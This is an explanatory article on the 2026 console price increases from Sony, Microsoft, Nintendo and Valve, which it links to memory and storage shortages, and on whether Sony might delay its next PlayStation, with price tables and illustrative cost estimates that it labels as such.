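The table compares US prices at the start of 2026 with prices after each maker's increase that year. The new PS5 prices come from Sony's PlayStation blog, and Fortune (2026) gives the size of each rise. The Xbox prices come from Gematsu's *Xbox Series global price increase announced* (2026). The Steam Deck OLED prices come from LeBlanc's *Valve Just Raised The Price Of The Steam Deck* (2026), and the Steam Machine prices come from Gamereactor's *Steam Machine no longer needs a reservation, for the 512GB model* (2026).

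| Device | Start of 2026 | After the increase | Change | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | 1 September |
| PS5 Digital Edition | $499.99 | $599.99 | 20% | 2 April |
| PS5 | $549.99 | $649.99 | 18% | 2 April |
| PS5 Pro | $749.99 | $899.99 | 20% | 2 April |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $399.99 | $499.99 | 25% | 1 August |
| Xbox Series S, 1 TB | $449.99 | $599.99 | 33% | 1 August |
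| Xbox Series X Digital, 1 TB | $599.99 | $749.99 | 25% | 1 August |
| Xbox Series X, 1 TB | $649.99 | $799.99 | 23% | 1 August |
| Xbox Series X, 2 TB | $799.99 | discontinued | – | – |
| Steam Deck OLED, 512 GB | $549 | $789 | 44% | 27 May |
| Steam Deck OLED, 1 TB | $649 | $949 | 46% | 27 May |
| Steam Machine, 512 GB | not yet on sale | $1,049 | – | June launch |
| Steam Machine, 2 TB | not yet on sale | $1,349 | – | June launch |

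Prices generally rose by more dollars for models with more storage. Microsoft added $100 to the price of its 512-gigabyte console and $150 to every 1-terabyte one. The 1-terabyte Series S went up by as much as the Series X, even though it has less DRAM. Valve added $60 more to the higher-capacity Steam Deck than to the lower-capacity one. Sony added $50 more to the PS5 Pro than to the standard PS5, which has at most half as much storage.

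Windows Central pointed out that Microsoft's cheapest console now costs as much as the Series X did at launch. The 1-terabyte Series X now costs as much as the 2-terabyte version did before Microsoft discontinued it. TrendForce forecast that memory would make up a larger share of parts costs for the 2-terabyte model than for any other console in its forecast.

Sony announced its increases on 27 March and applied them in other regions too:

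| Model | United Kingdom | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 Digital Edition | £519.99 | €599.99 | ¥89,980 |
| PS5 | £569.99 | €649.99 | ¥97,980 |
| PS5 Pro | £789.99 | €899.99 | ¥137,980 |

It also raised the price of the PlayStation Portal, a handheld for playing PS5 games remotely, to $249.99 in the United States.

Buyers had six days to get a PS5 at the old price. Xbox buyers had just over five weeks after Microsoft announced its increase on 25 June. Steam Deck buyers had no such chance, because the handheld came back into stock at the new price.

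### Why did Valve's prices rise the most?

Valve does not sell its hardware below cost to attract players, although it could use its income from games sold on Steam to do so. It declined to subsidise the Steam Machine because doing so "doesn't align with our beliefs", according to Bardhan (2026), in *Valve says Steam Machine is $1,049*. Under that policy, Valve has to pass most of any lasting increase in costs on to buyers.

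Microsoft was already losing money on each console. Xbox (2026) told customers in June that consoles, unlike phones and computers, typically sell "for less than they cost to make". Microsoft could therefore raise prices by less than its costs had risen and accept a bigger loss.

How much bigger depends on what Microsoft was paying, and its own statements differ. In the announcement, Microsoft said console storage and memory prices had risen more than 2.5 times. Two weeks earlier, in a message to staff published as Xbox's *Next 100 Days* (2026), chief executive Asha Sharma wrote that storage prices had more than doubled between autumn 2025 and February 2026 and had since doubled again, to more than four times their original level. Memory prices had followed "a broadly similar trajectory". The two statements may use different starting dates, or the lower figure may be an average that includes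 chips bought earlier.

Suppose the memory and storage in a 1-terabyte Xbox used to cost $100. This figure is invented, and the example ignores the shop's share of the price:

| Rise in memory and storage prices | New cost | Added cost | Left after the $150 price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | $250 | $150 | nothing |
| 4 times | $400 | $300 | $150 extra loss per console |

Microsoft's Xbox business had little other profit to cover such a loss. Sharma expected it to end its fiscal year with a margin of about 3%. Excluding the games publisher Activision Blizzard King, Xbox had spent more than $20 billion over five years on content, its platform and hardware subsidies, while its annual revenue fell by nearly half a billion dollars.

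Microsoft tried to soften the price rise with interest-free financing for up to 12 months and refurbished consoles at up to $100 off. It was also arranging for shops to accept old consoles as trade-ins and resell them at lower prices. Reselling used consoles also helps with supply, because they already contain their memory.

### Were tariffs responsible instead?

Microsoft and Valve both attributed their price increases to memory and storage. In its notice, Sony cited only "continued pressures in the global economic landscape", but TechInsights' *Memory Cost Boss Fight* (2026) attributed the PS5 increase to memory. Sony's remarks to investors in February support that reading. The company said it intended to limit the effect of "increased memory costs" on its games business, according to Thurrott's *Sony Earnings Rise Slightly but PlayStation 5 Sales Fall 4.1 Percent*.

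US tariffs complicate any price comparison that begins before 2026. Microsoft raised Xbox prices twice in 2025, and Windows Central attributes those increases largely to tariffs. The Series X launched at $500, cost $650 by the end of 2025 and went up to $800 in August 2026, so the memory shortage accounts for only about half of the $300 increase.

Fortune reported that Sony's March price increase was its second in less than a year and came when tariffs had disrupted global trade.

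Starting the comparison in January 2026 leaves out the 2025 price increases, but tariffs could still have influenced the later ones. A company that had been absorbing part of its tariff costs might have used its 2026 increase to recover some of them. Nintendo's cost forecast does not separate tariffs from memory either.

A global rise in the cost of parts is a simpler explanation than American tariffs or exchange rates for price increases in so many places at once. Sony raised prices in Britain, Europe and Japan on the same day as in America, and Microsoft's increase was worldwide. Valve also announced new Steam Deck prices in Canadian dollars, euros, pounds, Australian dollars and Polish złoty. American tariffs do not apply to a PS5 shipped to London or Tokyo, although a company can spread their cost over all its customers, and exchange rates also affect local prices.

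Other electronics were also getting more expensive. Apple announced higher prices for every device it makes on the same day as the Xbox announcement, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft blames "components crisis" for rising Xbox prices amidst AI greed*.

### Which devices ran out?

Valve's stock problems are clearer evidence of a memory shortage than its prices are, because tariffs also make consoles more expensive but do not stop factories from building them.

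By mid-February 2026 the Steam Deck was completely out of stock in the United States, Canada and parts of Asia, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve confirm Steam Deck stock issues due to "memory and storage shortages"* (2026). Valve noted on the store page that the OLED models might be out of stock intermittently in some regions because of "memory and storage shortages".

The cheapest Steam Deck, a $399 model with an LCD screen, had also sold out. But HotHardware's *Valve Confirms Steam Deck OLED Is The Latest Memory Supply Crunch Victim* noted that Valve had confirmed in December that it was discontinuing the model, so the sellout is weak evidence of a chip shortage. Without that model, the lowest Steam Deck price was $549, and later $789.

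Valve announced on 27 May that both OLED models were back in stock, unchanged except for the price. The title of HotHardware's *Valve's Massive Steam Deck OLED Price Hike Hits Ghost Inventory Online* suggests that buyers still had trouble finding one. The restock is consistent with Valve having been unable to afford enough memory at its old prices, then getting more once it was willing to charge customers hundreds of dollars extra. Price was probably not the only obstacle, though, as Valve's experience with the Steam Machine shows.

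Valve announced the Steam Machine in November 2025 for release in the first quarter of 2026. In February it moved the release to the first half of the year. Valve said scarce and increasingly expensive memory and storage meant it "must revisit our exact shipping schedule and pricing". It had not yet set a price, although The Independent's *Valve's Steam Machine console delayed thanks to an unlikely culprit* reported that Valve had increased it.

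On 22 June, Valve priced the 512-gigabyte model without a controller at $1,049. It said its original price goal was "no longer viable" and that the new price reflected what it had paid for components over the previous six months. Windows Central also quotes Valve as saying that at times it "couldn't source some of our components at all, at any price", and that this had reduced the number of units it could make for the launch.

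This is the clearest statement from any of these companies that memory could be impossible to buy as well as expensive. Valve did not name the missing parts, but it had just said that RAM and storage prices had changed the most. Valve was probably also in a weaker position than Sony or Nintendo, because it was launching a new device during the shortage and could not rely on stocks and contracts built up over years of production.

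Valve shared out the limited supply by taking reservations over several days, with no advantage for signing up first. It allowed one per household and kept separate lists for North America, for Britain and the European Union, and for Australia, according to Engadget's *Valve's Steam Machine starts at $1,049 with 512GB storage and no controller*. Wilson reported in *Valve gives an update on Steam Machine waitlist and reservations* that, as of July, Valve expected to clear the queue by the end of 2026.

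By 19 November, Valve had opened sales of the 512-gigabyte model to everyone, and its website showed delivery in three to five business days. Valve had also invited everyone on the reservation list for the 2-terabyte model to buy one. But it could not make enough machines for everyone on that model's waitlist, so it was closing the waitlist.

The 2-terabyte model is harder to supply because of its larger drive. It has about 1,500 gigabytes more flash than the smaller model and sells for $300 more. At the September 2026 spot price of about $20 for 64 gigabytes, the extra flash would cost around $480. Valve probably pays less than the spot price, and it bought its first batches before September, but each new 2-terabyte machine could still be considerably less profitable than the ones it sold at launch.

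Valve said it did not know how many more Steam Machines it could build or what it would charge for them. The 512-gigabyte model was in stock at the start of the holiday season. If it sells out again, buyers will have to wait for more stock, with no new waitlist to join, according to *512GB Steam Machine Is Finally In Stock, With No New Waitlist* (Lilly, 2026).

Less is documented about Microsoft's shortage. Sharma told staff on 10 June that Xbox was "unable to make as many consoles as players want to buy" and had suffered more than many competitors because of choices it had made over the previous five years. Sharma did not identify those choices in the message.

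The claim deserves some caution because a company with falling sales might prefer to blame supply. But Sharma made it in a message that was also frank about low margins and past mistakes, and listed it among problems Xbox had partly caused itself. It is also consistent with the decision two weeks later to raise prices and drop the model that used the most flash. Higher prices reduce demand, bringing it closer to what a company can build.

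### Was there a shortage of PlayStation 5 consoles?

Sony's case is harder to judge. In February it said it had secured enough memory for the consoles it would need through the end of 2026, Thurrott reported. By November it was describing its talks with memory suppliers as productive (Kerr, 2026, *Lifetime PS5 sales hit 97.9 million units*).

That month, however, Dent (2026) called PS5 consoles "expensive and hard to get" in the Engadget article *Sony is selling more PS5 games* and described Sony as struggling to meet demand. Sony's chief financial officer, Lin Tao, gave investors a different explanation, saying that PS5 sales were "gradually declining as expected" for a console at this stage of its life, as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *PS6 development is "progressing as scheduled," Sony assures*.

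Both accounts could be partly right. Sony's assurance, like Nintendo's in February, covered only the consoles it planned to build, so it could be true even if some shops ran out. Still, the evidence of a shortage is weaker for the PS5 than for the Steam Deck or Xbox, whose makers acknowledged one.

### PS5 sales before and after the price rise

These figures are for consoles shipped. MMOHuts' *Sony reports higher PlayStation operating income, but PS5 shipments fall* gives the holiday quarter and the nine-month total for 2025. WN Hub's *PlayStation reports a rise in first-half sales* gives July to September 2025. The first and last rows were calculated by subtraction.

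| Period | PS5 consoles shipped |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 2.5 million |
| July–September 2025 | 3.9 million |
| October–December 2025 | 8.0 million |
| January–September 2026 (three quarters) | 5.7 million |

Sony's console sales were already falling before the April price increase. Sony shipped 8 million consoles in the 2025 holiday quarter, about 16% fewer than the 9.5 million it shipped a year earlier. Its games revenue fell 4.1% in that quarter, which Sony blamed on lower hardware sales and a "challenging" holiday season.

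The decline then got worse. Sony shipped 11% fewer consoles in the first nine months of 2026 than in the six months from April to September 2025, when it shipped 6.4 million. The nine-month total includes January to March, when the PS5 was still on sale, so April–September shipments must have fallen by more than 11% on the year.

The console's age, which Tao cites, explains some of this. The PS5 came out in November 2020, and most people who badly wanted one had bought it long before 2026. But GamesRadar+ notes that PS5 sales are also behind those of the PS4 at the same point in its life, so age can't be the whole explanation. Sony had cut the PS4's price by then, while the PS5 cost more than ever. A limited supply would also have reduced sales, and its effect can't be separated from that of the high price using shipment figures.

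### How Sony earned more from fewer consoles

Operating profit in Sony's games division rose 27% to ¥409.1 billion from April to December 2025, even as console shipments fell. It rose by another ¥54.1 billion from April to June 2026 on steady sales, according to Game Industry Library. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Sony's game division profits rose 83% in September quarter* that profit rose 83% from July to September while PS5 sales dipped.

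This is possible because consoles bring in a lot of revenue but relatively little profit. Suppose Sony makes a $50 profit on a $650 PS5. If it sells two million fewer, it loses up to $1.3 billion in revenue but only $100 million in profit. Sony had a record 132 million monthly active accounts on PlayStation at the end of 2025. An extra 76 cents of profit from each would replace the $100 million.

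The $50 figure is hypothetical, but Sony's results suggest that existing players did make up the difference. Thurrott reported that revenue from Sony's online store reached a record high in the 2025 holiday quarter and that its subscription service, PlayStation Plus, contributed significantly to the results. Tao told investors in November that Sony aimed to earn more from its players through strong games and an expanded service.

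Sony could therefore expect console sales to fall while profit rose. If memory became so expensive that Sony lost money on each PS5, selling fewer consoles would raise profit in the short term but reduce game sales later.

Sony also raised its group operating profit forecast for the year to March 2027, from ¥1,720 billion in July to ¥1,870 billion in November, according to AlphaSense's *SONY GROUP CORPORATION Earnings*. This is limited evidence about PlayStation, since the group also sells music, films and image sensors. In April to June, the games division supplied about two-fifths of the growth in group profit.

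Microsoft and Valve were less able to do what Sony did. Xbox began the year with a thin margin and an admitted shortage of consoles. Valve earns money from players on any PC, so it has less need to sell its own hardware cheaply. It also had no large stock of Steam Machines made at earlier costs.

### American console sales in July 2026

American sales of PlayStation, Xbox and Nintendo consoles fell in July 2026 to their lowest July level since 2020, according to a headline in which GamesRadar+ blamed the memory shortage. In July 2020, many players were waiting for the PS5 and Xbox Series consoles, which came out four months later. Sales in July 2026 were also lower than in July 2021, when a chip shortage was limiting PS5 production.

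Higher prices can explain only part of this. The PS5 had cost $100 to $150 more since April, but the Xbox consoles kept their old prices until August and the Switch 2 until September. Microsoft and Nintendo had both announced their increases by July, so people buying before prices went up should have lifted sales that month.

Microsoft may have missed some of those sales because it could not build enough Xbox consoles. American sales would likely have fallen even without the shortage. Nintendo's were bound to compare poorly with the previous July because of the Switch 2's launch rush, and the PS5 and Xbox Series consoles were nearly six years old. The shortage reduced sales further, through prices at Sony and probably through supply at Microsoft.

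## Is Sony delaying the next PlayStation?

As of early December 2026, Sony had not announced a delay, a launch date or even a name for its next console, which is widely called the PS6. Bloomberg reported in February that Sony was considering a launch in 2028 or 2029, and Sony's chief executive later confirmed that the company had not settled on a date. Sony's statements since then fit a launch in late 2028 better than one in 2027, but 2027 is still possible.

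### What Bloomberg reported

The claim takes up one sentence of a long article on the memory shortage, published on 16 February 2026. Citing people familiar with the company's thinking, Mochizuki wrote that Sony was thinking about "pushing back the debut" of the console until 2028 or possibly 2029. He added that a delay would be a "major upset" to Sony's strategy for keeping players engaged between consoles. Sony did not respond to a request for comment.

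Mochizuki did not report Sony's original target date, how likely a delay was, or when Sony would decide. The unnamed sources could have been Sony managers, suppliers or game publishers, some of whom would know only part of the company's plans.

The article doesn't explain whether Sony was worried about the price of memory or about getting enough of it. Mochizuki used Sony as an example of how the shortage was threatening profits and "upending long-term plans", which could refer to either concern.

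The console's release date alone won't show whether Mochizuki's report was accurate in February. Sony could have considered a delay and still release the console in 2027, or it could choose 2028 for some other reason.

Other outlets dropped some of this uncertainty when they repeated the story. Insider Gaming's *PS6 May Be Released As Late As 2029* said that higher memory prices "will delay" the console. VGC's *Sony is considering holding back PlayStation 6 until 2028 or 2029* was closer to the original report and added no new sources.

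### A delay from what date?

In December 2025, Push Square's *PS6 Could Be Delayed Due to RAM Price Chaos* noted that Sony had not announced the console, so there was no official release date to delay. Push Square still thought all signs had pointed to a late 2027 release.

Sony had acknowledged in public discussions with AMD, which designs the PlayStation's processors, that it was working on a new console. In October 2025 Mark Cerny, who led the design of the PS4 and PS5, talked about bringing new graphics technology to a console "in a few years' time", which could mean 2027, 2028 or 2029.

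One argument for 2027 is the regular gap between consoles. Dark Horizons' *Potential PS6 Delay, GPU Price Rises Talk* arrived at that year by adding seven years to the PS5's launch, because seven years had also separated the PS3, PS4 and PS5. These are the launch dates in the United States:

| Console | US launch | Time since the previous console |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | 9 September 1995 | – |
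| PlayStation 2 | 26 October 2000 | about 5 years |
| PlayStation 3 | 17 November 2006 | about 6 years |
| PlayStation 4 | 15 November 2013 | 7 years |
| PlayStation 5 | 12 November 2020 | 7 years |

The last two of the four gaps between PlayStation consoles lasted seven years, and the earlier two were shorter. Another seven-year gap would put the next console in November 2027. Sony has tended to wait longer over time, so an eight-year gap would not be a sharp break with its past.

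The other argument for 2027 comes from leaks. According to TechRadar's *Sony CEO confirms the PS6 launch date is still undecided*, a leaker called Moore's Law Is Dead claimed that Sony would release three devices that year: two consoles and a companion handheld. If that is right, Sony could postpone one and still launch another on time.

Not everyone who claimed inside knowledge gave 2027 as the plan. Henderson, in *RAM Price Increases Could See Next-Generation Console Releases Delayed*, wrote in December 2025 that console makers were aiming for a window of 2027 to 2028. Whether a 2028 launch counts as a delay depends on which plan Sony really had:

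| Launch | Time since the PS5 | If Sony had planned for late 2027 | If Sony had planned for 2027–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 7 years | on time | on time |
| November 2028 | 8 years | one year late | on time |
| November 2029 | 9 years | two years late | about one year late |

Mochizuki's phrase "pushing back" implies that Sony had been planning to launch before 2028.

### Are the other reports of a delay independent?

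Several outlets reported a possible delay before and after Bloomberg did. Their number means little if they all relied on the same few people.

The games site Insider Gaming published Henderson's report about two months before Bloomberg's. Henderson first mentioned the rumour on the site's weekly show on 19 December 2025, then wrote that manufacturers were debating a delay in the hope that memory makers would expand production and prices would fall. Henderson described concern about both the availability of memory and the cost of mass-producing a console at a competitive price.

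The article doesn't name Sony, however, and describes its sources only with phrases such as "from what we've heard".

Within days, other outlets had added company names to the story. TrendForce's *Sony, Microsoft Reportedly Weigh Delaying Next-Gen Game Consoles Beyond 2028* (2025) named Sony and Microsoft, citing the Chinese technology site ITHome, which had cited Insider Gaming. Henderson had not named either company, and TrendForce gave no other source for the names. Sony and Microsoft were the obvious candidates because Nintendo had released the Switch 2 only that June.

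In February, Insider Gaming presented Bloomberg's article as corroboration of its own report, but it was partial at best. Both outlets reported that expensive memory might delay new consoles, but Henderson wrote about manufacturers in general and gave no new date. A launch in 2028, one of the two years in Bloomberg's report, would still fall within Henderson's original window. The two reporters may also have shared some sources.

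In June the Swedish games group Embracer published an industry analysis that mentioned a PlayStation delay to 2028 or 2029. *PlayStation 6 Release May Be Delayed to 2029 According to New Report* (Connolly, 2026) quoted the passage and presented it as new information. Embracer credited the idea to "some analysts" and described Sony as "now considering pushing back the debut of its next PlayStation console", which is Bloomberg's exact wording. Embracer added only that the original date was 2027.

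Embracer almost certainly took the claim from Bloomberg, directly or through an analyst's note. It publishes PlayStation games and might know something about Sony's plans, but a company with its own information would have little reason to attribute it to analysts and repeat a news agency's wording. Push Square's *'Some Analysts Believe Sony Is Considering Pushing the PS6 Back'* (2026) also covered the passage and described the late-2027 plan itself as a rumour.

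Analyst David Gibson of MST Financial wrote in 2026 that Sony expected the PS5's life to be extended and that its successor was "likely to be delayed longer than many expected", as quoted in VGC's *Sony says PlayStation 6 development is ‘progressing as scheduled’* (2026). In the quoted passage, Gibson does not explain how he knew what Sony expected.

Harding-Rolls of Ampere Analysis expected the next PlayStation to launch at the end of 2028, based on Sony's announcement that it would stop producing game discs in January 2028. Harding-Rolls took this as a sign of Sony's plans for the console and predicted that at least the standard version would have no disc drive, because leaving it out is an easy way to cut costs, TechRadar reported.

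This forecast does not depend on Bloomberg's sources, but the disc announcement is weak evidence for any particular launch year. A console without a disc drive could launch in November 2027, two months before disc production ends, as easily as in November 2028. And Sony may have decided to end production because players were buying fewer PS5 discs.

Only Henderson and Mochizuki, then, appear to have had inside sources for a possible delay, and only Mochizuki's were about Sony in particular.

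### Does the Switch 2 price rise support Bloomberg's report?

Mochizuki reported that Nintendo was considering a price increase for the Switch 2, and Nintendo announced one in May. This makes the article slightly more credible, but it provides little evidence about Sony.

A price rise was easy to predict in February because Furukawa had declined to rule one out two weeks earlier, and analysts had already estimated how large it might have to be.

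Suppose a reader in February thought there was a 50% chance that Mochizuki's sources on Nintendo were good. Suppose also that a reported price rise had a 90% chance of happening if the sources were good, and still a 70% chance if they were poor, because memory was getting so expensive. Once Nintendo raised the price, the reader should have increased the 50% to only about 56%. These percentages are invented, but similar ones would also give a small change.

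Mochizuki also attributed the claim about Nintendo to people familiar with its plans, and the claim about Sony to different people, who were familiar with Sony's thinking. Someone who knows what Nintendo intends to charge for a console already on sale may not know when Sony will launch a new one.

### Claims that Sony still plans to launch in 2027

Not all leaks after February pointed to a delay. Four days after covering the Embracer analysis, Connolly reported an industry insider's claim that the console would still arrive in 2027 despite difficult economic conditions (*PS6 Won't Be Delayed to 2028 or 2029, According to Industry Insider*, 2026).

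In September, a hardware leaker known as KeplerL2 claimed that the PlayStation 6 would launch in November 2027, according to GAMINGbible's *PlayStation 6 launch month claim surfaces, complicating disc-to-digital shift* (2026). KeplerL2 also claimed that the console had been "taped out", meaning that engineers had sent the finished chip design to the factory. Engineers then test the factory's first samples and correct any faults before mass production, which often begins a year or more after the tape-out.

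A tape-out by September 2026 would leave enough time for a launch in November 2027. Sony could still hold the finished design until memory became cheaper or easier to buy, so KeplerL2 could be wrong about the launch month even if the information about the chip is correct.

Like the reports of a delay, these claims come from people whose access to Sony's plans outsiders can't check. Sony's own statements are more useful, though the company has avoided giving a date.

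### What Sony has said

In February 2026, Sony assured investors that it had enough memory for the PS5 for the year, but that doesn't indicate when the next console will be released.

At a briefing on Sony's results on 8 May 2026, a journalist asked how the memory shortage would affect console prices over the next one to three years. A Sony executive, whom TechRadar identifies as chief executive Hiroki Totoki, replied that the company had "not yet decided" when it would launch the new console or what it would charge (*Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The transcript gives an interpreter's English, so the exact wording deserves little weight.

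Totoki expected memory prices to stay very high in Sony's fiscal year from April 2027 to March 2028, because supply would still be short. A November 2027 launch would fall in that year.

This answer is the best support for Bloomberg's report, because a named executive publicly linked the launch decision to memory. It does not confirm that Sony had set a 2027 date and was considering abandoning it. Totoki also mentioned ways to cope without a delay: cutting the cost of non-semiconductor parts, finding new ways to sell the console and changing the business model. Sony was running simulations to compare its options.

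At the same briefing, Tao gave investors the first sign of how much Sony was spending on the new console. The games division made an operating profit of ¥463.3 billion in the year to March 2026, or ¥601.7 billion without one-off costs. Sony forecast ¥600 billion for the following year, roughly level with that adjusted figure. Tao said Sony was increasing its investment in the next-generation platform, and that profit from the current business would otherwise grow by a double-digit percentage.

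Based on those figures, growth of 10%, the smallest double-digit rate, would have brought profit to about ¥662 billion, so the additional investment must be at least roughly ¥60 billion ($400 million at ¥150 to the dollar). Sony was clearly developing the console in earnest by the spring of 2026, whatever launch date it planned.

In August 2026, Totoki gave The Wall Street Journal an interview, mostly about Sony's film and television business. The newspaper reported that Sony "still hasn't fixed a date for PS6's launch" (quoted in Raisbeck, 2026, *PS6 release date hasn't been decided yet*).

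Raisbeck and TechRadar both blamed the memory shortage. That is a reasonable reading of what Totoki had said in May, but the Journal's sentence gives no reason. TechRadar's headline also quoted Totoki as saying that Sony had to "take some action" to survive. It is hard to tell whether this remark was related to the console without knowing the question he was answering.

Raisbeck thought the lack of a date so close to 2027 made a 2028 launch more likely. Sony's public silence is weak evidence for this. It announced the PS4 on 20 February 2013, less than nine months before the console went on sale. It announced the PS5's name and holiday 2020 launch in October 2019, 13 months ahead, but did not give the exact date and price until eight weeks before release. On the PS4's timetable, Sony would not announce a November 2027 launch until about February 2027. Connolly noted that Sony also has a commercial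 reason to wait, because players may stop buying the PS5 once they know its replacement is coming.

However, Totoki told the Journal that Sony had not made the decision. A company needs to order parts and reserve factory time well before a launch, so each month without a decision makes a November 2027 launch harder to achieve, though in August Sony still had 15 months.

On 5 November 2026, Tao told investors that research and development on the next platform was "progressing as scheduled", GamesRadar+ reported. Sony intended to make "solid progress in preparing for" the platform in the fiscal year starting April 2027. Tao expected investment in it from that year onward and promised an announcement "at an appropriate time".

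Output Lag's *Sony confirms PS6 is on schedule* (2026) reported that Sony would start spending on developing the console in April 2027. That can't be literally true, because Tao had already included higher next-generation investment in the forecast for the year beginning in April 2026. Tao may have meant a new and larger stage of spending, such as preparing factories and buying parts for mass production. Output Lag also noted that Sony had mentioned the investment in May.

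Sony does not appear to have said anything more in the following weeks. On 30 November, *PS6 LIVE*, a running page of news about the console, still gave Tao's remarks as the latest official update (Brigstock, 2026).

### How can development be on schedule without a launch date?

Designing a console and deciding when to sell it are separate tasks. Engineers have to finish the processor, test it, write the system software and send development machines to game studios. They can do all of this on schedule while managers wait to see what memory will cost and how much they can buy.

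The development schedule determines the earliest date Sony can launch the console, but the company can choose a later one. If the console is due to be ready by the summer of 2027, for example, Sony could launch it that November or a year later, and development would be on schedule in either case.

Sony has never published the schedule either. If Sony decided in early 2026 to move the launch from 2027 to 2028 and gave its engineers new deadlines, Tao could truthfully say in November that they were meeting them. Tao's statement is good evidence that the engineering has not run into serious trouble, but it does not contradict Bloomberg's report.

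What Tao said about the coming years is more helpful for judging the launch date:

| Launch | Sony's fiscal year | Fit with Tao's remarks in November |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | April 2027–March 2028 | possible, but Tao described this as a year of preparation |
| November 2028 | April 2028–March 2029 | good, with a full year of preparation and investment beforehand |
| November 2029 | April 2029–March 2030 | possible, with more than two and a half years of investment before launch |

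Tao's phrase "solid progress in preparing" suggests that Sony won't launch the console in 2027, since a company would normally expect more from the year it releases its first new console in seven years. A 2027 launch is still possible, because Tao might have been vague to avoid revealing it. The argument against 2029 is that Sony was already spending heavily in 2026, and each extra year would delay any return on that money.

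Sony's plans for buying memory do not show whether it is delaying the next PlayStation. In November the company said it had "aligned on the quantity of memory needed for our projected unit sales" for the year from April 2027, as quoted by VGC. It was discussing the PS5 and did not say whether the projected sales included a new console.

Sony shipped 7.8 million PS5 consoles by the end of March 2021, less than five months after launch. To match that with a successor launched in November 2027, it would need memory for nearly eight million consoles in addition to the memory it needed for the PS5.

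In May, Sony told investors that it had agreed, to some extent, on the price of its memory for 2026 as well as the quantity. Its November statement about the following year covered only quantity, so Sony could have enough memory for a launch and still not know whether it could sell the console at a price players would accept.

If Sony does wait until 2028, the memory shortage may not be the only reason. Its PlayStation business was growing more profitable without a new console, and VGC reported that *Grand Theft Auto VI* had helped Sony raise its forecasts for games revenue and profit. Sony could therefore keep selling its current console for longer even if memory were cheap.

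Sony normally publishes its forecast for the new fiscal year in May. If it plans to launch in November 2027, its May 2027 forecast should include several million extra consoles, and the added revenue and launch costs would be hard to hide from investors. If Sony instead forecasts another year of falling console sales and rising investment, a launch before April 2028 will be very unlikely.

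## Would waiting until 2028 or 2029 make the next PlayStation cheaper to build?

Sony would probably save only a little on memory by waiting until November 2028, but it might save much more by waiting until 2029. TrendForce expects memory prices to rise through at least the first half of 2027 and fall in 2028, but Sony would have to buy the chips for a 2028 launch months before the console went on sale. Chipmakers, however, expect the shortage to last years longer. If they are right, Sony would give up a year or two of sales and still pay high prices.

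### What the memory might cost

In October 2026 KeplerL2, the leaker who had claimed a November 2027 launch, wrote that DRAM and flash alone would cost Sony "over $680" per console, according to VGC's *PlayStation 6’s memory costs alone exceed $680 per console, it’s claimed* (2026). KeplerL2 said the parts had cost far less when Sony finalised the design. VGC notes that the leaker has been right about AMD hardware before, but that record doesn't show that KeplerL2 knows what Sony pays for memory.

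Sony has not confirmed the specification either. According to TechSpot's *Sony still hasn't decided when the PlayStation 6 will launch*, it had reportedly settled on AMD's Zen 6 processor design, RDNA 5 graphics and GDDR7 memory, the successor to the PS5's GDDR6. Leakers commonly put the amount of memory at 30 gigabytes, nearly twice the PS5's 16. The example below assumes that amount and 1 terabyte of storage.

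At the September 2026 spot price, a terabyte of flash costs about $320. That leaves $360 of KeplerL2's $680 for 30 gigabytes of DRAM, or $12 per gigabyte. Sony's real price for GDDR7 is not public, so every price in this table is illustrative:

| Memory prices | DRAM per GB | 30 GB of DRAM | 1 TB of flash | Total per console |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: half the middle price | $6 | $180 | $160 | $340 |
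| Middle: matches KeplerL2's claim | $12 | $360 | $320 | $680 |
| High: a quarter above the middle price | $15 | $450 | $400 | $850 |

American shoppers were paying about $675 for 32 gigabytes of DDR5 in November, or $21 per gigabyte (Pritchard, 2026, *RAM Prices in 2027*). A company that orders memory for millions of consoles should pay well below retail, so $12 is plausible.

TechSpot also reported that the console's parts cost almost $1,000 in total. If memory and storage make up $680 of that, everything else costs about $320, and memory's share is around two-thirds, compared with the 36% TrendForce forecast for the PS5 Pro.

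### Sony's options

Sony could launch in 2027 at a high price or at a loss, use less memory, or wait. The table applies the illustrative costs above to each option and assumes the other parts cost $320. It leaves out the shop's share of the price, shipping, tariffs and marketing, so the real results would be worse.

| Option | Parts cost | Selling price | Result per console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2027 at a high price | $1,000 | $1,099 | $99 left |
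| Launch in 2027 at a loss | $1,000 | $699 | $301 loss |
| Launch in 2027 with 20 GB and 512 GB of storage | $720 | $699 | $21 loss |
| Wait, and memory halves in price | $660 | $699 | $39 left |
| Wait, and memory costs the same | $1,000 | $699 | $301 loss |
| Wait, and memory costs a quarter more | $1,170 | $699 | $471 loss |

A high price protects Sony's profit on each console but reduces the number of buyers. Joost van Dreunen of the research company Aldora told GamesIndustry.biz that "north of a grand is the floor" for the next generation. VGC reported that Manu Rosier of the market researcher Newzoo expected companies to keep basic models under $999 and charge more for premium ones. Both spoke months before KeplerL2's claim. In September, *The PlayStation 6 Could Be Sony's First $1,000 Console* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported another industry forecast of a four-figure price.

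Shawn Layden, a former PlayStation president, told Kotaku in July that a four-figure price would greatly slow the console's adoption, especially as it might launch with only six to twelve games, according to 3DM's *索尼前总裁担心PS6真卖1000美元 估计没人会买* (2026). He also struggled to imagine what would persuade someone happy with a $500 PS5 to upgrade. In October, he repeated that players might not "pull out $1,000" for small improvements, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fans might not "pull out $1,000" for PS6 and Project Helix*.

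Layden no longer works for Sony, and his remarks are an opinion about demand rather than information about the console. The Steam Machine offers some evidence against that opinion, because more people wanted the $1,349 model than Valve could supply. But Valve had few machines to sell, so this shows only that some people will pay that much, while Sony would want to match the 7.8 million consoles it shipped in the PS5's first months.

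**Launching at a loss** would attract more buyers, but losing $301 per console on 7.8 million consoles would cost Sony about $2.3 billion, or ¥350 billion at ¥150 to the dollar. That is nearly three-fifths of the ¥600 billion operating profit Sony forecast for its games division in the year to March 2027. If Sony earned $20 from each game sold, a player would have to buy about 15 games to cover the loss on one console.

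Sony has sold a console below cost before. It launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006 at $499 and $599, which was expensive for the time but still less than the console cost to build. Its games division lost more than ¥230 billion that fiscal year.

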